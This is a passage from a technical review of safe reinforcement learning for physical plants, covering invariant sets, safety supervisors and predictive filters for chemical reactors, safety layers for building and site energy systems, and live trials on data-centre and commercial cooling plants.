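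For the reactor, the largest set covers the whole temperature range but only a slanting band of concentrations. The energy balance shows that at the upper limit of 355 K, the coldest coolant can stop the warming only if the concentration is below about 0.51 moles per litre. At the lower limit of 345 K, the warmest coolant can stop the temperature from falling only if the concentration is above about 0.40 moles per litre, because a weaker mixture does not react fast enough to maintain the temperature.

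Bo and colleagues calculate the set with a graph-based algorithm from earlier work. Broadly, such algorithms divide the state space into small cells and delete every cell from which no action leads to a remaining cell, until nothing more needs deleting. This works well for two states, where 100 values per state give 10,000 cells, but a plant with 12 states would have $10^{24}$ cells at the same resolution.

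The result is a polygon, which Bo and colleagues write as $\Omega = \{s : As \le b\}$. Each row of the matrix $A$, with the matching entry of the list $b$, describes one edge. The controller can check whether a state is in the polygon by testing a few inequalities.

### Training with the set

The agent trains in the model before it controls the reactor, and the invariant set changes this training in three ways. The agent receives a reward of 10,000 when the next state is inside the set and −1,000 when it is outside. Every episode starts inside the set. When an action takes the reactor out of the set, the training program resets the reactor to its previous state, so the agent can try again instead of spending the rest of the episode with a reactor that can no longer be brought under control.

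The reward uses reward shaping, but the penalty comes much earlier than usual. By comparison, *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) subtracts 1,000 from the reward in a polymerisation reactor once the temperature error passes 50 degrees, a condition that represents thermal runaway. The decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier. A penalty at the edge of the invariant set applies to the action that made the reactor uncontrollable.

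Bo and colleagues trained 20 agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 10,000 episodes of 200 control periods each. They then tested each policy without a filter for another 10,000 episodes, and counted an episode as a failure if the reactor left the invariant set. The failure rate averaged 8.42% and ranged from 0.02% for the best agent to 13.90% for the worst.

Agents trained without the set could start, and earn the high reward, anywhere within the physical limits. Such an agent earns 10,000 for reaching 354 K from the doomed state above, even though the reactor is about to overheat. The table compares average failure rates as training gets longer.

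| Training episodes | Without the invariant set | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34.30% | 8.42% |
| 20,000 | 25.84% | 8.30% |
| 30,000 | 19.83% | 6.55% |
| 40,000 | 16.56% | 5.52% |
| 50,000 | 14.58% | 4.84% |

After 10,000 episodes with the set, agents failed less often than after 50,000 without it. The comparison changes the reward, starting states and resets together, so it does not show which helped most. It also leaves out the work of calculating the set.

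Even the 4.84% would be far too high for a real reactor. With a control period of 6 seconds, an episode lasts 20 minutes, so the reactor would become uncontrollable about once every 20 episodes, or every seven hours. Longer training lowers the rate slowly and doesn't guarantee that the reactor stays controllable.

### A supervisor that retrains the agent

Bo and colleagues therefore put a safety filter, the Safety Supervisor, between the trained agent and the plant. In each control period it takes these steps:

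1. The agent proposes an action, and the model predicts the next state.
2. If the predicted state is in the invariant set, the supervisor applies the action.
3. If not, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted failure, updates its policy and proposes again from the same state.
4. If the agent has not found a safe action after a fixed number of updates, the supervisor takes one from a backup table.

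The unsafe action happens only in the model, so the agent can learn from it without harming the reactor. Engineers can fill the table in advance with actions from a cautious conventional controller or with random actions that pass the check. Some algorithms for calculating invariant sets also produce a list of safe actions for each state. The actions in the table are safe but chosen without regard to production, so Bo and colleagues prefer to let the agent find its own safe action when there is time. Unlike a projection, the method does not look for the safe action nearest to the agent's proposal.

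The proof that the reactor never leaves the set is by induction. If the reactor is in the set now, a safe action exists by definition. The supervisor applies only safe actions, so the reactor is still in the set one period later, and the same argument applies again. The proof requires that the set is calculated correctly, the reactor starts inside it, the model predicts the next state exactly, and the supervisor finds the safe action. The formal theorem allows unlimited retraining and an agent that never stops exploring and so eventually tries every action.

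Near the edge of the set, almost any coolant setting except the coldest may be unsafe, so an agent that searches by trial and error could need more attempts than a real controller has time for. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the table having a safe action for every state in which retraining fails.

In the simulation, the supervisor kept the reactor inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. This confirms that the program works as designed, but it is weak evidence about a real reactor, because the supervisor made its predictions with the same equations used to simulate the plant. The change in the agent is more informative. When it ran without the supervisor, it failed in 7.91% of episodes before online training, but in only 0.02% after learning from the supervisor's corrections.

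### Allowing for the worst disturbance

A real feed varies, so Bo and colleagues next let the feed's concentration differ from normal by up to 0.1 moles per litre and its temperature by up to 2 degrees. Fresh feed replaces about a tenth of the tank's contents in one 6-second period. Feed that is 2 degrees too warm therefore heats the contents by only 0.2 degrees, but feed that is 0.1 moles per litre too strong adds enough reactant to warm them by another 2 degrees later.

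From some states in the original set, certain disturbances can now push the reactor out of that set regardless of how the coolant is adjusted. The robust control invariant set excludes these states. From each state that remains, some action keeps the reactor in the robust set for every disturbance within the stated bounds. The robust set is smaller than the original but similar in shape.

A single prediction is no longer enough to approve an action. The supervisor instead searches the allowed disturbances $w$ for the one that takes the reactor furthest over an edge of the set:

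$$J^* = \max_{w}\;\max_i\;\big(A_i\,\hat s_{k+1} - b_i\big).$$

Here $\hat s_{k+1}$ is the predicted state under disturbance $w$, and $A_i$ and $b_i$ describe edge $i$. If $J^*$ is zero or less, no allowed disturbance can push the reactor past an edge, and the supervisor applies the action. Otherwise, the agent retrains on the worst case. The state and action are fixed during the search and the disturbance enters the equations linearly, so the supervisor can use a standard solver for mixed-integer linear programmes, which combine linear formulas with yes-or-no choices (here, which edge to test).

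Agents that trained on the robust set and had no supervisor failed in 6.41% of episodes. With the supervisor and the worst-case search, the reactor stayed inside the robust set in all 10,000 episodes. When Bo and colleagues switched off the search and checked only the undisturbed prediction, 28 episodes failed. That is a low rate, but the simulation drew each disturbance at random and independently of the last. With the search off, an upstream fault that kept the feed too strong for several minutes would probably cause more failures. The worst-case search would still cover such a fault as long as the deviation stayed within the assumed bounds.

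One search took 0.20 seconds on average on a desktop computer, well within the 6-second control period. Each retraining update needs ten searches, or about 2 seconds, which leaves time for two updates before the supervisor must act. The theorem allows infinitely many updates, so a real reactor, limited to two, would depend heavily on its backup table.

### Production inside the set

The agents described so far were trained only to stay inside the set. Bo and colleagues also trained agents on a reward that increases as the amount of unconverted reactant falls. All of them stayed in the robust set in 500 test episodes. The agent with this reward scored 2.2% higher on production than the safety-only agent, and one also trained to aim for temperatures between 348 and 352 K scored 3.4% higher.

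The most productive steady state in the undisturbed reactor is at 354.98 K and 0.41 moles per litre, only 0.02 degrees below the limit. Running there throughout an episode would score about 18% more than the better of the two agents. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a varying feed would soon push a reactor this close to the limit over it. Bo and colleagues attribute the agents' distance from the optimum to the reward, which makes them balance production against the risk of a penalty. A smaller penalty might have made the agents more productive without making the reactor less safe, since the supervisor would have stopped any dangerous action anyway, but they did not test this.

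### A backup plan at every step

The supervisor requires the whole invariant set to be computed in advance, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this computation with a predictive safety filter. The filter requires only a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe and a fallback controller that keeps the plant safe from there. For every action the agent proposes, the filter searches for a plan that begins with that action and ends in the small set.

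The method comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first step and then plans again. An ordinary MPC controller looks for the plan with the best performance. The predictive safety filter only looks for one that stays safe and changes the agent's proposal $a$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0 - a\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\;\; s_i \text{ safe},\;\; a_i \text{ allowed},\;\; s_N \in \Omega_{\text{end}} .$$

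The plan starts from the current state $s_0$ and has $N$ steps. The small safe set $\Omega_{\text{end}}$ is usually called the terminal set. If a plan exists with $a_0 = a$, the agent's action $a$ goes ahead unchanged.

In the invented reactor, the terminal set could be all temperatures up to 360 K, with full cooling as the fallback. Suppose the reactor is at 361 K and the agent proposes turning the cooling off for one minute, which would raise the temperature to about 365 K. A one-step check would accept this because it is 15 degrees below the limit, but the filter would reject it because full cooling could not bring the temperature back down. If the agent instead proposes 30 kilowatts of cooling for a minute, the reactor reaches about 363 K, and full cooling then needs between seven and eight minutes to return it to 360 K. A filter that plans ten minutes ahead accepts this proposal, but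 one that plans five minutes ahead rejects it even though it is safe. Planning further ahead therefore lets the filter accept more safe actions, but the plan takes longer to calculate.

If the filter cannot find a new full-length plan at some later step, it still has the rest of its last one. If the model is exact, that plan's first action brought the reactor to the predicted state, and the remaining $N-1$ steps still lead to the terminal set. The filter replans over this shorter horizon and shortens it again each time the full-length search fails. Once the reactor reaches the terminal set, the fallback controller takes over. Safety thus depends on finding one plan at the start, after which the reactor always has a path to the terminal set.

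The predictive filter defines its safe set indirectly, as all the states from which it can find a plan, whereas someone has to supply a control barrier function beforehand. The later version, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, demonstrates the method on a simulated quadrotor with 12 states and four inputs, too many for a grid of cells. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period.

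### How accurate the model must be

With an imperfect model, the plant does not end up exactly where the plan predicted, and the rest of the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger leave room for this by tightening the limits more and more along the plan. In step $i$, the plan may use only a fraction $1-\epsilon_i$ of each limit, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}} .$$

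The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin. The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can return the plant to its plan after a deviation, with smaller values meaning a faster return. In the pendulum test, $\epsilon$ was 0.02 and $\rho$ was 0.99, so the plan could use 98% of each limit in its first step, 80% in the tenth and 62% in the twentieth and last.

For any margin $\epsilon$, there is a largest tolerable model error $\hat e$. If the real error stays below $\hat e$ with a chosen probability at all times, and the filter finds a plan at the start, the plant is guaranteed to stay safe with at least that probability. The guarantee also requires that feedback can shrink small deviations from the plan, which rules out plants that their actuators cannot steer well.

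The theorem shows that $\hat e$ exists but does not give its value. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it in simulation by lowering the permitted error until every sampled run stays within the limits. The resulting guarantee is partly statistical and depends on how well the simulated plants represent the real one.

A model learned from data is more accurate in some states than in others, so the filter also restricts its plans to states and actions where the estimated error is small enough. As the agent explores near the edge of this region, new data improve the model and the region grows. If the initial model is too poor, the filter finds no plan, and the engineer has to collect more data or change the margin.

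In the test, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. Its motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, and the first data came only from near the bottom. The terminal set consisted of slow swings within 30 degrees of the bottom, where the motor can stay off. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the top without violating the limits. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the limits.

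A reactor would be harder to protect this way than a pendulum, because errors in an Arrhenius rate grow as the mixture warms. If the invented reactor's true $E/R$ were 10% higher than the model's and the two reaction rates agreed at 360 K, then at 368 K, where the margin is already gone, the reaction would release 5% more heat than predicted.

The terminal set must also be invariant. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that numerical approximations of an invariant set are generally not invariant themselves, so a plan that ends in one may have no safe continuation. Engineers often soften the requirement by letting the planner miss the terminal set for a large penalty. The controller then always has an action to apply, but safety is no longer guaranteed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to reach a safe region and then adds a layer that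 keeps the agent within a control invariant set. Its experiments use models of a unicycle and a quadrotor.

### Planning before the agent starts

Schäfer and colleagues recently moved the planning out of the control loop. They use MPC in advance to compute which state-action pairs are feasible, meaning that the plant can still respect its limits afterwards. While the agent learns, a filter projects each unsafe action it proposes onto this stored set. Because the filter no longer has to plan, it can run at the high speeds that machines need. In tests on a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, the agent explored successfully and settled on a stable policy. For a larger plant, the stored set would grow just as a map of the invariant set does.

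*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses MPC only during training, to set bounds on the agent's actions. In operation, a simpler filter replaces MPC. The filter relies on a limit to how fast the system's response can change and needs no heavy optimisation. The test case was a simulated wing in turbulence.

MPC can also supply the agent's first policy. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) tests this on a simulated reactor based on a real industrial accident. The desired reaction releases moderate heat. A second reaction, which breaks down the solvent, releases seven times as much per mole and becomes significant at 480 K, the safety limit. Its activation energy is so high that warming from 470 to 480 K multiplies its rate by about 70, while the desired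 reaction's rate only doubles.

Braniff and Tian approximate the reactor with a linear model around its operating point, which is 5 degrees below the limit, and solve the MPC problem for all states in advance. The solution divides the states into seven regions, each with one linear control formula. A neural network can reproduce these formulas exactly. They add trainable layers whose outputs initially cancel to zero, so the agent's initial policy is the MPC policy. The agent then learns in small steps, without random exploration.

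| Agent | Violations in 50 training episodes | Average test cost before training | Average test cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, good random start | 1 | 800 | 664 |
| DDPG, poor random start | 9 | over 30,000 | 604 |
| Agent starting from MPC | 0 | 94.3 | 92.2 |

The agent that started from MPC was safer and ran at a far lower cost, but training lowered that cost by only 2% and made the agent slightly worse in four of the ten test episodes. Its lack of violations therefore shows mainly that the MPC policy was already safe. No filter checked the agent's actions, and Braniff and Tian describe their confidence in steady improvement as heuristic. Safari's imitating agents also began safely but violated the limit once they looked for better policies. Fifty episodes of cautious learning may not be enough to show whether this agent would do the same.

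### If the cooling fails

An invariant set also depends on the cooling working. In the reactor of Bo and colleagues, a mixture at 350 K with 0.5 moles of reactant per litre is well inside the set. If the flow of feed and coolant stopped, the remaining reactant would heat the mixture by about 105 degrees, to 455 K, and no coolant setting could prevent it.

Engineers call this final value the adiabatic temperature, the temperature the contents would reach if everything reacted and no heat escaped. In this reactor, the energy balance gives it as $T + 209\,c_A$. Limiting it restricts how much unreacted material may build up, even when the reactor is cool.

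*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) includes such a limit, alongside one on the actual temperature, for a simulated polymerisation reactor that is gradually filled with monomer, the raw material of the polymer. The agent adjusts the numbers in an operating recipe, which operators can read before they use it, rather than setting the coolant directly. Conventional PID controllers then carry out the recipe and hold the temperature. Both limits matter when the agent chooses how quickly to add monomer, because adding it fast to a cool reactor can raise the adiabatic temperature while the actual temperature stays low.

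## Buildings and local energy systems with known constraints

On a site that produces its own heat, the main constraint is that the machines together must supply the heat the buildings need. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) builds a safety filter based on this constraint and tests it on a simulated site.

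The site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a gas-fired combined heat and power (CHP) unit, a hot-water store, a battery, a wind turbine and solar panels. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets the output of the boiler, the heat pump, the CHP unit, the hot-water store and the battery. Its reward falls as the energy bill rises and as the gap between heat supply and demand grows.

### Capacities and the heat balance

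Each machine has a capacity constraint. If $Q$ is its heat output, then

$$z\,Q^{\min} \le Q \le z\,Q^{\max}, \qquad z \in \{0,1\},$$

where $z$ is 1 when the machine is on and 0 when it is off. The CHP unit, for example, produces between 500 and 1,000 kilowatts of heat or none at all. The range of actions open to the agent already respects these limits, so the filter doesn't have to check them.

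It does have to check the heat balance:

$$\big|\,Q_{\text{boiler}} + Q_{\text{heat pump}} + Q_{\text{CHP}} + Q_{\text{store}} - Q_{\text{demand}}\,\big| \;\le\; Q_{\text{tol}} .$$

$Q_{\text{store}}$ is positive when the store releases heat and negative when it absorbs heat. An agent that picks from continuous values would almost never hit an exact balance, so Ceusters and colleagues allow a tolerance of 15% of demand. They acknowledge that this is relatively high and chose it to limit computation. Electricity needs no check, because the simulation assumes a grid connection large enough to cover any difference.

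The sum is exact, but the agent sends control signals to the machines, and the heat a signal produces depends on temperatures and how full the store is. Ceusters and colleagues fit models of this relationship to past records, with average errors between 4 and 13 kilowatts per machine. They describe the result as hard-constraint satisfaction, which here means that the models predict output within 15% of demand.

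### What happens to a rejected action

The check needs only the current state and the proposed action, and it returns yes or no. It works the same way for any learning algorithm, and even for an agent that acts at random, so an operator can replace the algorithm without rewriting the constraints. Ceusters and colleagues propose two ways of handling a rejected action.

SafeFallback replaces the agent's rejected action with the action of a simple rule. If demand is below 500 kilowatts, the boiler supplies everything. From 500 to 1,000 kilowatts, the CHP unit supplies everything, and above that it runs at full output while the boiler supplies the rest. The agent learns from a record of the rule's action and the reward it earned. It also learns from a second record, which pairs its own rejected action with the same next state and a lower reward, although that action never reached the plant.

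GiveSafe needs no fallback controller. When an action is rejected, the agent receives a penalty, stays in the same state and proposes again until an action passes. This is similar to the reactor's Safety Supervisor, but without the backup table. An untrained agent needed up to 52 seconds to find an acceptable action, which is short compared with 15 minutes.

For comparison, they test OptLayer, an existing projection method. Suppose demand is 800 kilowatts and the agent proposes 400 from the heat pump and 200 from the store. This is 25% short of demand, so the check fails. The table shows what each method might send to the plant, assuming projection measures distance in kilowatts and enforces an exact balance.

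| | Boiler | Heat pump | CHP | Store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 600 kW |
| SafeFallback | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 kW |
| GiveSafe, a possible next try | 0 | 500 | 0 | 200 | 700 kW |
| Projection | 0 | 500 | 0 | 300 | 800 kW |

The 700 kilowatts pass because they are only 12.5% short, which is within the tolerance. The fallback rule also relies on the tolerance, because at a demand of 1,100 kilowatts it assigns 100 kilowatts to the boiler, which cannot run below 200.

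### Before and after training

Ceusters and colleagues trained each agent for 15 simulated years and tested it on a separate week. The scores in the table are relative to the trained agent without protection, and higher is better. "Mismatch" is the gap between heat supplied and demanded, as a share of total demand. All values are averages of five runs.

| Protection | Score before training | Score after | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
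|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer (projection) | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

The unprotected agent produced far too much heat at first and too little by the end, because heat costs money. It needed about two years and five months of experience to match SafeFallback's first-day score.

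With SafeFallback, the mismatch grew during training. The fallback rule aims for an exact balance, but as the agent took over, it learned to save money by supplying less heat than the buildings needed while staying within the tolerance. A smaller tolerance would limit this. The totals do not show how many control periods had a large shortfall or how large the worst one was.

OptLayer's mismatch was slightly above 15% before training because it used simpler formulas for the machines. When Ceusters and colleagues gave SafeFallback similar formulas for the heat pump and the store, its initial mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%.

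### Constraints that improve with data

Projection made poor decisions at first, because the nearest feasible action to a random proposal is still close to random. SafeFallback started well but could not enforce an exact balance. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods in OptLayerPolicy, which uses the fallback rule when a proposal's distance from the nearest feasible action is above a threshold and projection otherwise.

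A second version, GreyOptLayerPolicy, also corrects the constraints. It writes each one as $c = \bar c + \hat c$, where $\bar c$ is the engineer's formula and $\hat c$ is a small neural network trained on data from the machines' operation. The networks cover the heat pump and the hot-water store, the two machines with the least accurate formulas. They are retrained weekly in the first month and monthly after that. Within two simulated years, the average error fell from 3.64 to 1.14% of the output range for the heat pump and from 4.18 to 2.21% for the store.

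| Control method | Score before training | Score after 10 years | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback rule alone | 97.2% | – | 6.3% (no training) |
| No protection | 35.7% | 100% | 22.3% |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% |

The rule in the first row is only a few lines long and involves no learning, yet it comes within 3% of the unprotected agent's final score and has less than a third of its mismatch. The best agent's combined penalty for energy cost and mismatch is about 7% lower than the rule's.

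More accurate constraints raised the score but did not reduce the mismatch. Ceusters and colleagues explain that an agent trying to save energy pushes the site to the limit of the balance and exploits whatever model error remains. They also attribute a mismatch of around 5% to the simulation itself, which leaves out the PID controllers that would correct small errors on a real site. The corrected constraints take about 2 seconds per decision to compute, instead of 0.3.

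Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, have since tested OptLayerPolicy on real electrical equipment. They built four copies of a house's electrical installation, each with a battery, solar panels and a simulated car charger. The filter checked the power balance every 5 seconds to keep the grid connection within its limit. Over 48 days, the learning agent's electricity cost was 25.5% higher than that of the other controllers, though it was still in training. Although the balance only adds up electrical power, it was hard to enforce exactly. The agent exceeded the grid limit by a total of 593.9 watt-hours, against 27.1 for a decision tree prepared in simulation. Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the filter permits safe learning if the constraint formula is accurate, but that the method remains error-prone.

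### Projection inside the policy network

In these designs, the agent learns about the filter from penalties and the rewards for corrected actions. Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, instead make the projection the last layer of the policy network. With their method, PROF, the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's output would change the projected action.

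Let $\hat a$ be the network's output, $a^*$ the projected action and $J$ the cost that training tries to reduce. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat a} = \Big(\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \hat a}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial a^*} .$$

For a single linear limit with slopes $g$, the linear safety layer's formula for $a^*$ gives

$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial \hat a} = I - \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{g\cdot g}$$

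whenever the projection changes the action. If the output is already safe, the result is just the identity matrix $I$ and training proceeds as usual.

In the server hall with $g = (1,-1)$, all four entries of this matrix are 0.5. Suppose that saving fan power calls for less airflow, a change in the direction $(0,-1)$. Multiplying by the matrix turns this into $(-0.5,-0.5)$, which means less air but colder air, so the predicted hall temperature stays the same. The matrix removes the part of the change that would overheat the hall, so the agent learns to save energy while staying at the temperature limit.

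The same property can keep the action stuck on the boundary. If the best action is well inside the safe region but the network's output is outside, training has to move the action directly away from the limit, in the direction $(-1,1)$. The matrix turns this into $(0,0)$, so the action doesn't move. Chen and colleagues therefore add $\lambda\lVert a^* - \hat a\rVert^2$ to the cost. This term pulls the network's output back towards the safe region, where ordinary training can continue.

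Most constraint sets have no closed-form projection, so PROF solves an optimisation problem for each action and finds the projection's slopes by differentiating the equations that hold at the solution. This requires the set of allowed actions to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two allowed actions is also allowed.

### Heating a building in Pittsburgh

Chen and colleagues tested PROF on a simulation of a 600-square-metre university space with water-based radiant heating. The agent sets the water temperature between 20 and 65 °C. The room must stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C when occupied and within a wider range when empty. The transition model is linear in room temperature, water temperature, weather and occupancy, and its error on new data is 0.14 °C. Every 15 minutes, PROF projects a plan for the next three hours and carries out its first step.

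The agent first learned to imitate a conventional controller that turned up the heating only when people arrived, so the mornings began cold. With the projection added, the agent preheated the room from the start, although its training examples included no preheating. A limit that applies at 8:00 restricts the planned water temperatures from 5:00 onwards. After a month, the agent had also learned to save energy by keeping the room near the bottom of the permitted range.

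The table compares heating demand from January to March, scaled so that a conventional controller's demand is 100. The last column shows the average predicted share of occupants dissatisfied with the temperature.

| Controller | Heating demand | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 9.7% |
| Gnu-RL, an earlier learning agent | 96.9 | 9.6% |
| Imitation with projection, no further learning | 106.0 | 8.6% |
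| Projection applied, but ignored in training | 100.8 ± 6.1 | 9.2% |
| PROF | 93.0 ± 5.2 | 9.7% |

The last two agents used the same projection, so the difference of about 8% comes from accounting for the projection during training. With only five runs and a spread of 5 to 6 points, the size of this advantage is uncertain. The 4% advantage over Gnu-RL is smaller than the spread.

The room still became too cold on some winter mornings, when three hours of full heating were not enough. Like the overheating reactor, the building had reached a state from which no available action could keep it within its limits. Chen and colleagues suggest planning further ahead. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids such states directly. For a simulated household with a battery and a heat pump, it computes a set of states from which the controller can return to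 the permitted range within one time step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) keeps a similar household between 18 and 24 °C with reachability analysis, which calculates the states the system could reach next.

In a second test, PROF controlled solar inverters on a simulated power grid, starting from a randomly initialized neural network, and met the voltage limits in all 604,800 one-second steps. The linear grid model had a known upper bound on its error, and Chen and colleagues tightened the voltage limits by that amount. For the building model they had only an average error, which cannot guarantee that the building stays within its limits.

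### A comfort formula in the reward

Many building controllers use a penalty for discomfort and no filter. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the penalty's weight in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump. A larger weight reduced violations but increased energy use, and the energy needed to avoid one degree-hour of violation grew by about two orders of magnitude over the range of weights they tested. They also tested Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight automatically during training but restrict only the expected total of violations.

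Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, change what the penalty measures. They use the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), an international standard that applies an energy balance to the human body. It combines air temperature, radiant heat, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity into a score from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot). The reward is

$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{energy}} + 0.2\Big(1 - \frac{|\text{PMV}|}{3}\Big) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grid}},$$

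where the last term penalises electricity use when power is expensive. If the PMV rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the reward drops by about 0.07, and the agent can make up for this by improving the energy term by 0.11. The formula defines discomfort more carefully but doesn't prevent it.

The experiment used five simulated homes and about 5.7 years of training. A rule-based controller scores 1 on every measure in the table, and lower scores are better.

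| Comfort term | Weight of grid term | Electricity cost | Swings in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a setpoint range | 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| PMV | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.78 |
| None | 0 | 1.35 | 2.36 |
| Distance from 21 °C | 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.47 |

Every learned policy cost more than the rule-based controller. The PMV reward beat the two simplest rewards, but those also gave less weight to the grid term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the physics. The setpoint reward had the same weights as the PMV reward and did slightly better.

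The simulator also did not provide indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature in the PMV formula. Because the agent cannot change the weather, this comfort term probably had little influence on what it learned. The study reports no indoor comfort results, so it is still unclear whether the PMV reward reduces violations.

### Certifying a policy after training

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore freely in simulation. Then they check the finished policy. The simulation models eight houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco, as eight zones that must stay between 20 and 26 °C. They aim to prove that the policy takes every state in this range to another state in the range.

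The proof starts from recorded steps. If a recorded state led to a safe temperature, a very similar state should lead to a similar temperature. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. With one constant for each influence, the next temperatures can differ from the recorded ones by at most

$$r = L_T\,d_T + L_m\,d_m + L_a L_\pi\,d_s + L_w\,d_w .$$

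The subscripts stand for zone temperatures ($T$), other measurements such as weather and occupancy ($m$), control settings ($a$), the policy network ($\pi$), the whole state ($s$) and disturbances ($w$). Each $d$ is the largest distance to the nearest recorded example. If every recorded next temperature lies between $20+r$ and $26-r$, the zone temperatures can never leave the range of 20 to 26.

The four terms are 0.372, 0.277, 0.332 and 0.016 °C, so $r$ is 0.997 °C. The permitted range extends 3 degrees either side of its midpoint, 23 °C, and $3 - 0.997$ gives the reported margin of 2.003 °C. This margin is measured from the midpoint, not from the limits, so recorded temperatures may lie between about 21 and 25 °C. As evidence for this condition, Ziadi and colleagues report that all zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C for a simulated year, which is a weaker result than the theorem requires.

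Ziadi and colleagues also certified a different policy from those in their energy comparison. In that comparison, a PPO agent used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller and had at least one zone outside the range in 15.4% of time steps. Another learning algorithm, SAC, saved 27.6% but had violations in 37.8% of steps. For the certificate, they retrained PPO with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort and do not report that policy's energy use.

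If the theorem's conditions held, it would guarantee no violations for any disturbance within the assumed bounds. But the building's Lipschitz constants are estimated as the largest rates of change in the simulated data, and the true constants may be larger. The distances $d$ are also too small, because they measure only how close recorded states are to each other. If all the records were near 21 or 25 °C, every record could have a close neighbour even though no record was near 23 °C.

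The reported $d_T$ is 0.0107 °C. It would take more than $10^{19}$ records to cover every combination of eight temperatures between 20 and 26 °C that finely, but a simulated year has only 52,560. The certificate is therefore credible only close to conditions that occurred in the simulation. It also applies to one fixed policy, so an agent that kept learning in the real houses would need a new certificate after every update.

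## Trials on real cooling plants and a combustion engine

Few researchers have let a learning agent control real equipment. Those who did usually lacked an accurate physical model of the plant, so physics played a smaller part in these trials than in simulated ones. Engineers set most of the limits, and models fitted to data predicted which actions would cross them.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an early trial at a Google data centre, where an agent regulated temperature and airflow on a large server floor. The agent began with little prior knowledge and explored for a few hours, with limits on the range of each setting. It then planned its actions using a model fitted to the results. It kept conditions safe and ran the cooling more efficiently than the existing controllers.

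Restricting the settings to a range requires no forecast, but someone has to choose a range in which every combination of settings is harmless. Lazic and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source shows that it was more than predictive control. The survey does count two later trials in commercial buildings.

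### Two buildings and 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two three-month live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane. One agent ran a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus. The other ran the plant of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Both plants used chillers to produce the cold water that cools a building's air. Chillers move heat from this water into a second water loop, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The existing controller followed a list of rules called the Sequence of Operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics. Every five minutes, the agent received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the water temperature each chiller should deliver and the number of pumps to run. Its reward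 was the negative of the plant's energy use.

The agent had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 limits on sensor readings. The limits on settings were easy to enforce because they needed little or no prediction. For example, a chiller's target temperature had to be between 4.4 and 11.1 °C, so the agent never generated a candidate action outside that range. Limits on sensor readings were harder to enforce because the readings depend on how the plant responds to an action.

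### A margin that grows with uncertainty

Luo and colleagues forecast those readings with ten neural networks. Each network takes the state and a proposed action, and predicts the energy use and the most extreme value of each reading that has a limit over the next 15 minutes. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and are trained on the same data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar actions and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

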